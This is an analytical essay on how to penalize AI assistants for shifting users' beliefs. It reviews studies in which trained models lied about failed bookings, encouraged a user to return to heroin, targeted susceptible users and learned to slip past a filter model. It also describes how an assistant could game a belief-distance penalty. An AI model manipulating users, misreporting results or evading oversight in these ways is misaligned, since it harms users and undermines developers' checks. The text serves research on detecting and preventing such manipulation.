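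The PUPPET data set contains conversations with 1,035 people in Britain and the United States. Each person picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. They rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. They then exchanged five to ten messages with GPT-4o and rated the statement again. In some conversations, GPT-4o had a hidden instruction to steer the person towards something harmful, such as depending on the AI or giving away private data. In others, it had a hidden goal meant to benefit people, or no hidden goal.

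Shen and colleagues first tried several existing tools for detecting manipulation and deception. Most of the scores had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved. The best one, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.137. As in the Google DeepMind experiments on harmful manipulation, how manipulative a conversation looked was a poor predictor of its effect.

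Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict the change directly. Four models were given each conversation and the person's first rating, and predicted the second. Their predicted changes correlated with the real ones at between 0.38 and 0.46. But the median change was close to zero, so always predicting no change is a strong baseline. Its average error would be about 16 points, the average size of a change in either direction.

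| Forecast | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| No change for anybody | about 16 |
| GPT-4o | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.6 |

By this measure, only GPT-4o clearly beat the forecast of no change. The models could tell to some extent which conversations had changed people's views, but they weren't good at judging by how much. Giving them the person's demographic details and personality scores made little difference to most of them. All four are well behind the best models now in use, which might do better. Even so, a transcript is unlikely to reveal everything about how a reader responded to it.

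An error of 15 points is tolerable when the alternatives are far apart. In the medicine example, the warning leaves the user 0.05 from b* and the false reassurance leaves her 0.90 away, so a designer could easily tell them apart. The same error is much less tolerable if one explanation leaves her at 0.75 and another at 0.85.

The models were more accurate about groups than about individuals. On average, their predictions were between 1.6 points too low and 2.8 points too high. Random errors mostly cancel over many conversations. If each prediction is typically off by 20 points, the random error in the average over a thousand conversations is only about 0.6 points. A developer could therefore use such predictions to check whether a new version of an assistant shifts its users' beliefs about vaccines, even though the prediction for any one user would be nearly worthless. The developer would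 need to check different groups of users separately, because opposite shifts in belief can also cancel.

Llama's predictions were worse when the AI was pursuing a harmful goal, because they exaggerated how much people's beliefs would change. The other three models showed no significant difference. A developer who uses one model to estimate another's influence should test the first model's accuracy separately on the conversations he is most worried about.

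PUPPET also doesn't show whether the changes were improvements or how long they last, because people gave their second rating straight after the conversation. Some of its statements, such as that AI can provide emotional support, are so vague that two people could agree about everything and still rate them differently. Shen and colleagues defend this vagueness as true to life, but part of an apparent change in belief may be a change in how someone reads the statement.

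### Learning from how things turn out

Sometimes nobody has to simulate a better-informed user, because the user later finds out what happened. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to training chatbots. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards a model for replies that people rate highly soon after reading them. At that point, people can only predict how well the advice will work out, and the reply itself may have distorted their predictions.

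The difference between the two kinds of feedback comes down to whose beliefs about the world go into the calculation. Let U be how well things go for the user in a given state of the world. Then

foresight value = average of U, weighted by the user's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = average of U, weighted by the probabilities in a separate model of the world

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. The right set at the best price is worth 1 to her, and a set without 8K is worth −1. A chatbot persuades her to buy a set by making her 90% sure that it has 8K. The foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, whether or not the set has 8K. If the model of the world includes shop records showing that it doesn't, the hindsight value is −1.

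Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger language model played the customer, made a choice on the chatbot's advice, saw a simulated outcome, and then said which of two conversations it preferred. For comparison, they trained other chatbots on preferences that the simulated customer gave before seeing any outcome. As this training went on, the ratings rose but the customer's choices got worse. These chatbots learned to exaggerate the good features of products and leave out the bad ones.

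The researchers then tested two of the shopping chatbots on 200 people. Each person had a requirement to meet, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about the features and prices of three products. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and could keep or return it.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
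| Satisfaction straight after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after any news of the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People were about equally pleased with both chatbots when they made their decisions, although one gave much worse advice. This is good evidence against relying on immediate approval. The benefit of hindsight training may also extend beyond shopping. On a separate set of tests for invented information, the hindsight-trained model scored 0.50 and the other scored 0.43, although neither was trained on similar tests.

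Hindsight is an attractive substitute for b* because the designer only has to show someone the outcome and ask what she thinks, not say what an informed person would believe. But this means judging beliefs by their results, and a false belief can have a good result. About one in twenty users like the woman with the two medicines would come to no harm from taking both. If the assistant had falsely reassured such a user, she would look back on it as good advice. Simulation can help because a designer can run the same decision many times and include the nineteen in twenty cases that end badly. But to get the probabilities right, the simulator already needs something close to b*.

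People also learn little about the options they turn down. In the study, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone the chatbot had wrongly talked out of buying a suitable television never learned of the mistake. The same could easily happen with medicines. A user whose assistant wrongly tells her that a safe combination is dangerous will probably stop taking one of them, see that she has come to no harm, and credit the assistant. Simulating the rejected option would correct this, but it would mean relying even more on the simulator.

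The method works best when the outcome arrives soon and everybody can recognise it, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for longer chains of events, in which one decision leads to another. Choosing a career or a religion would be an extreme case. Ten years after leaving her church, a woman could say a great deal about how her life had gone, but she could only guess from other people's lives how it might have gone if she had stayed.

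## What happens when the assistant makes the estimate

If nobody can check an estimate of b* for years, it matters a lot who makes it. The assistant is the obvious candidate because it has read the studies and talks to the user, but it is also what the penalty should restrain. Its estimate might contain an honest error, which comes from poor evidence or reasoning and which better evidence would correct. Or it might contain a strategic error, which persists because it earns the assistant a higher score. A strategic error doesn't require intent to deceive, since training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, and that can include a habit of making estimates that raise its score.

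### An honest mistake

Suppose a user takes a herbal remedy alongside her heart medicine and has a credence of 0.2 that the remedy interferes with the medicine. She then reads a study whose result was four times as likely if the remedy interferes as if it doesn't. Her odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so her credence is now 0.5. There is no other evidence, so b* is also 0.5.

The assistant finds two newspaper articles about this study and mistakes them for reports of two different studies, so it multiplies the odds by four twice and estimates b* at 0.8.

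| What the assistant does | Her credence afterwards | Distance from the estimate (0.8) | Distance from b* (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Persuades her | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |

A level penalty applies to whatever distance remains, so the assistant gains 0.3 by persuading her. The recorded distance falls by 0.3, even though the true distance rises by the same amount. In the developer's records, the assistant would appear to have corrected a misinformed user.

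The same mistake would help some other users. Someone who starts at 0.05 is 0.45 away from b*, and moving her to 0.8 reduces that to 0.3. Moving a user to the estimate helps her if her own error was larger than the assistant's. Here it harms everyone who starts between 0.2 and 0.8, and it does the most harm to people who were exactly right.

A level penalty also encourages the assistant to focus on claims it has misjudged. Suppose a user asks about 100 claims. On 90 of them the assistant's estimate is correct and she is 0.05 away from it. On the other ten she is correct and the estimate is 0.3 too high. If the assistant brings her to its estimate every time, the recorded improvement is 90 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.3 = 7.5. The real improvement is 4.5 − 3 = 1.5, a fifth of the recorded figure. If the assistant has time to discuss only ten claims, the penalty gives it a reason to choose the ten it has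 wrong, because bringing her to its estimate on one of those reduces the penalty six times as much as on one of the others.

### The same mistake with millions of users

People's ordinary mistakes partly cancel. If 10,000 users are each wrong about the remedy by around 0.2, in random directions, their average credence is typically about 0.002 from b*. After the assistant moves them all to 0.8, the average is wrong by 0.3. This matters wherever a society relies on pooled opinion, as in elections, juries and markets.

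Asking several people protects a user less if they all rely on the same assistant. Suppose she consults three friends, each of whom has a 20% chance of being wrong. If they judge independently, the chance that all three mislead her is 0.8%. If they all repeat what the same assistant told them, and it is wrong 10% of the time, the chance is 10%, more than twelve times as high. The risk is higher even though the assistant is wrong half as often as each friend, and their agreement would probably reassure her.

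A shared source has an advantage here, because correcting it once corrects it for everybody. Pharmacists already rely on shared databases partly for this reason. But somebody has to notice the mistake, and fewer people will be able to if most of them believe it.

*Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum post that draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, describes how this could happen without bad intentions. In one of its scenarios, technology companies use AI to reply to misinformation and improve the replies by measuring how well they work. The post argues that this ends up much like optimizing the AI to persuade people of the positions experts and authorities hold. It cites the removal of posts proposing a laboratory origin for COVID-19 as a failure of fact-checking, and it doubts that even a careful effort at truthfulness could avoid locking in existing biases. The scenario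 is speculative, but it closely matches what a level penalty would do with a mistaken expert consensus.

### Estimates that serve another purpose

An assistant that sets its own target can profit from the choice in at least three ways.

When the evidence supports a range of credences, the assistant can pick whichever one suits it. Suppose competent reasoners could place the claim about the remedy anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. An assistant rewarded for satisfying users has a reason to estimate 0.5 for a user whose credence is already 0.5, and 0.9 for a user whose credence is already 0.9. It incurs no penalty in either case, and neither user hears anything unwelcome. A developer that sells the remedy would prefer an estimate of 0.5 for both users.

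An auditor who looked at one of these conversations would find a defensible estimate. To detect the pattern, she would have to compare estimates across many users and check whether they followed the evidence or the company's sales. Even this might not be conclusive, because b* can properly depend on what a user believed before seeing the evidence, so some agreement between the estimates and users' opinions is legitimate.

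The assistant can also influence the opinions the developer uses to set the estimate. Suppose the developer sets the estimate each month to the average credence of users who have gone through the evidence with the assistant's help. If slanted summaries raise that average by 0.1 a month, the estimate goes from 0.5 to 0.8 in three months while b* stays at 0.5. Users' credences stay close to the estimate, so the recorded penalty stays small. A developer can prevent this by collecting opinions only from people who have never discussed the subject with the assistant. Such people may be hard to find once most of the public uses an assistant, and they may still be influenced by friends who use one.

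Finally, the assistant can cite what the user "would" believe to override what she says. Suppose she has read the study, listened to the assistant's case for 0.8, and answered that she isn't convinced. The assistant can treat her answer as a sign that she still isn't fully informed, and carry on trying to persuade her. Nothing she says can then count against the estimate, because the assistant assumes that whenever she disagrees, she doesn't yet know enough.

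An assistant that keeps its estimate unchanged when a user refuses to agree is reasoning badly as well as being rude. Suppose it is 80% confident that she would agree with it if she were fully informed. Suppose also that, among users who have heard its case, 20% of those who would agree if fully informed still refuse, compared with 80% of those who wouldn't. Her refusal should then lower the assistant's confidence from 80% to 50%. If it stays at 80%, it has assumed that her judgement carries no information. A designer could require the assistant to adjust every estimate in response to the user's objections, but somebody would have to decide by how much.

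### What models learn from users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied a system that had a related weakness because it could influence the users who scored it. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with ordinary safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model to imitate the highest-rated sixteenth and avoid the lowest-rated sixteenth.

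| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user confides a harmful wish, such as going back to heroin | Support for the wish | Encourage it |
| A user wants a booking, but the booking system fails | Not hearing about the failure | Claim success, or cast doubt on the plan |
| A user is unsure about a risky act | Going ahead, because the simulated user then had a good experience | Leave out the drawbacks |
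| A user asks a slanted political question | Agreement | Agree with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a transplant patient wondered whether to skip the drug that stops her body rejecting her new organ. The model replied, "You know your body best, so trust your gut." An assistant can therefore steer a user as easily by flattering her judgement as by overriding it.

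In the settings above, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then changed the first setting so that only 2% of users did, and gave the model notes on each user's character. The model learned to encourage harm among the 2% and to behave well with almost everyone else. One test used two copies of a restaurant owner called Mateo, who had shouted at his staff and his wife and wanted to stop. The model offered to explore the causes of his anger when the notes described him as receptive to feedback, but told him to shout more often when they described him as believing the chatbot was infallible.

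In further experiments, half the users rewarded harmful replies, and the model learned to identify them even when its notes didn't mention gullibility and the only clue was their favourite colour. When it had no notes and had to rely on subtle hints in users' messages or on a second exchange, 75% of its conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

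Targeting like this would be hard to find in an assistant's estimates of b*. If the estimates were 0.3 too high for 2% of users and correct for everyone else, the average error would be only 0.006. In the experiment, standard tests also missed the problem. Scores on benchmarks for flattery and toxic language often barely changed after training, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, they matched the original model's scores.

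Williams and colleagues also had models write out their reasoning in a hidden scratchpad. They found some apparent scheming, but more often the reasoning was distorted to justify whatever training had rewarded. This makes strategic error harder to separate from honest error than the definitions suggest. An assistant might give a convenient estimate with sincere-looking grounds, and a reader could not tell from those grounds that a different reward would have produced a different estimate.

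The experiment shows that training can produce such behaviour, but it doesn't measure how common the behaviour is in products. The users were simulations, the booking system always failed, and risky choices always turned out well at first. Gemma 2 models, which are from another family, developed similar behaviour, but all the models tested were small by current standards. The researchers thought that running repeated rounds of training with real people would be very expensive and might be unethical.

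### Persuasion and accuracy

A level penalty would also train an assistant to be good at moving people to a chosen credence. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) examined what happens to accuracy when language models become more persuasive. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models instructed to argue for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the results with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They also used a language model with web search to check 466,769 of the models' claims. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

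Telling models to offer facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. But it also made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to offer facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment, and 72% and 82% in another.

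One of the training methods resembles what a level penalty would encourage. A second model predicted how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind, and the system sent the reply predicted to change it most. On Llama models, this increased the effect on opinions by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. That loss is small, but the method rewarded only changes in opinion, so it had no safeguard against a larger loss.

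The models' false claims probably weren't the reason they were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no evident link with persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The models seem to have become less accurate because they made so many claims. This suggests that a designer could penalize false statements without losing much of the assistant's ability to correct people. Without such a penalty, an assistant could bring a user to exactly the right credence on one claim while leaving her with several false beliefs about others.

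An assistant's mistake may also keep affecting users' beliefs after the developer corrects it. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect on their opinions remained. If an assistant's mistake about the remedy raised a user's credence by 0.3, and the effect faded at the same rate, her credence would still be more than 0.1 too high a month later, even if the developer had fixed the estimate the next morning.

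Neither study tests an informed baseline. Williams and colleagues rewarded approval, and Hackenburg and colleagues measured movement towards positions the researchers had assigned, regardless of whether the evidence supported them. An assistant penalized for distance from b* might behave better than these models if its estimates were good. But the studies show why a designer shouldn't assume the estimates will stay good once the assistant's score depends on them.

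### Safeguards and what they cost

The most direct safeguard is to have someone else make the estimate, so that the assistant can't choose a convenient target. But the other estimator can still make honest mistakes, and may make the same ones as the assistant. If two systems each count a study twice on 10% of questions, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of questions. If they learned from the same articles and the second repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both will be wrong on 5%.

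The assistant may also learn to exploit whatever the estimator overlooks. Williams and colleagues tested a similar setup, in which a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, discarded harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm. In the booking conversations, the filter had access to the error messages hidden from users, and its instructions explained that concealing them was deception. The trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by warning a woman who wanted tickets to *Swan Lake* about the ballet's slow pace. The filter often let such replies through. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training was less effective, even when they made up 75% of the data, and it improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was.

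Human estimators would need protection from the assistant as well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, at changing people's views on British policy. The debaters helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. It also persuaded 48% of the people who had started out opposed, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. If a panel of doctors asked the assistant to explain the evidence, they might well end up reporting its opinion as their own.

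An independent panel would therefore have to do its own reading, which is slow and expensive, and it couldn't cover every question users ask. It would also need to know something about each user's prior beliefs, so a second organisation would hold private information about them.

A clipped penalty is easier to set up. It applies only to increases in distance, so it removes the assistant's reason to move the user from 0.5 to 0.8, but it also doesn't penalize the assistant for staying silent when the user badly needs correcting.

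It also doesn't completely remove the effects of the mistake. The user starts 0.3 from the mistaken estimate, so the assistant can move her credence anywhere from 0.5 to 1 without penalty if it has some other reason to do so. Another user might already have a credence of 0.8 because she read the same two articles. If the assistant discovers that both articles describe the same study and tells her before anyone has updated the estimate, her credence falls to 0.5 and the assistant receives a penalty of 0.3 for a good correction.

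Wide ranges protect users in a similar way. If the estimator adds a margin of 0.3 on each side of 0.8, the range runs from 0.5 to 1 and includes b*, so the assistant gains nothing by changing the first user's belief. But it could now persuade her that the remedy certainly interferes, again without penalty. A margin wide enough to allow for the estimator's mistakes also lets a good deal of manipulation go unpenalized. The assistant shouldn't choose the margin itself, because a range from 0 to 1 would free it from the penalty altogether. A designer could penalize wide ranges, but would then have to decide how much precision the evidence justified.

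### Letting the user see the estimate

If the assistant shows the user the estimate and the grounds for it, she can object. For example, if it lists the two articles, she may notice that both describe the study she has read. Showing the estimates also makes it harder for a company to give different users different ones, since users can compare them.

Unfortunately, the grounds are also what persuades people. In the 2025 experiments, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Conversations in the conditions that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive averaged 22 claims, about 30% of them inaccurate. A user would have to find six or seven inaccurate claims among them, and few would try. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue, who are also the least able to check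 its claims.

Limiting the length and speed of the assistant's replies might help. The AI in those experiments wrote 294 words per reply on average, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to messages of roughly human length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. An assistant could show the three or four facts that matter most, including the strongest one against its estimate, and give her time to look them up. But this would slow down good corrections as well as bad ones, and some true conclusions take more than four facts to support.

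Brief grounds can also be misleading. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes a scenario in which regulations require AI systems to explain themselves but don't define a correct explanation, so developers train their systems to give reasons that merely sound plausible. The distorted reasoning that Williams and colleagues found in their models suggests this could happen without anyone planning it. The user needs grounds that she or someone else can check, such as the name of the study, more than an account of how the assistant reached its number.

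It may be wiser for the assistant to say "The evidence supports 0.8, and here is the study" than to tell the user she "would believe 0.8 if fully informed". Both make much the same claim about the remedy, but she can answer the first by saying that the evidence supports something else. She can hardly argue with the second, because it is about a hypothetical version of herself.

### Staying out of contested questions

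The assistant could also decline to estimate b* where informed people disagree. In the optimistic scenario of *Risks from AI persuasion*, assistants avoid controversial topics, and independent groups certify some systems as truthful. The certified systems tend to report what different groups think instead of answering directly, so most people are reasonably happy with them.

A commenter on the post explains why philosophy in particular might call for this. Developers can ask people whether an argument persuaded them as easily in philosophy as in other fields, but philosophy has no agreed test of whether the argument was correct. Training would therefore reward persuasion without any check on correctness. The same problem arises with the question of whether the woman in the earlier example should leave her church.

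Abstaining denies users help on the questions where they often want it most. It also gives a company that sells the remedy another reason to pay for criticism of the study, since the assistant may then stop warning anyone. Whoever decides which disputes are genuine could influence public opinion more than any single estimate does.

An assistant can still influence people when no target is set. The average condition in the 2025 experiments moved political opinions by 9.4 points, and an assistant with no estimate of b* for a political question would incur no penalty for a shift of that size. The designer would still need rules about how the assistant discusses the question, such as equal space for each side or a ban on pressing a user who has asked to change the subject.

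### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the informed baseline can answer that every baseline requires someone to make an estimate. The uninfluenced baseline requires a designer to estimate what a user would have believed without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues' estimates, for example, made their unpenalized recommender look much better than it was. The endorsement standard requires predicting what the user will approve of, unless the assistant constantly interrupts her to ask. Under a means-based standard, somebody has to judge what counts as manipulation, as GPT-4o-mini did when it let the remarks about *Swan Lake* through.

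The reply is right that estimation is a problem for targets other than b* too. The honest error about the remedy would cause the same problem for an uninfluenced baseline. If a designer wrongly estimated that the user would have believed 0.8 without the assistant, a level penalty would again give the assistant a reason to move her there from 0.5. Much of the danger therefore comes from rewarding an assistant for moving people to a target, whichever target the designer picks.

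But the standards differ in who can show that an estimate is wrong. Researchers can check an estimate of the uninfluenced baseline against a control group. Under the endorsement standard, a user can say that she doesn't approve of what the assistant did, and her answer counts directly. Only the fully informed user, who doesn't exist, could settle whether an estimate of b* is right. For the herbal remedy, a pharmacist can still read the study and point out that the assistant counted it twice. For many claims about politics or religion, no one else can correct the assistant in this way.
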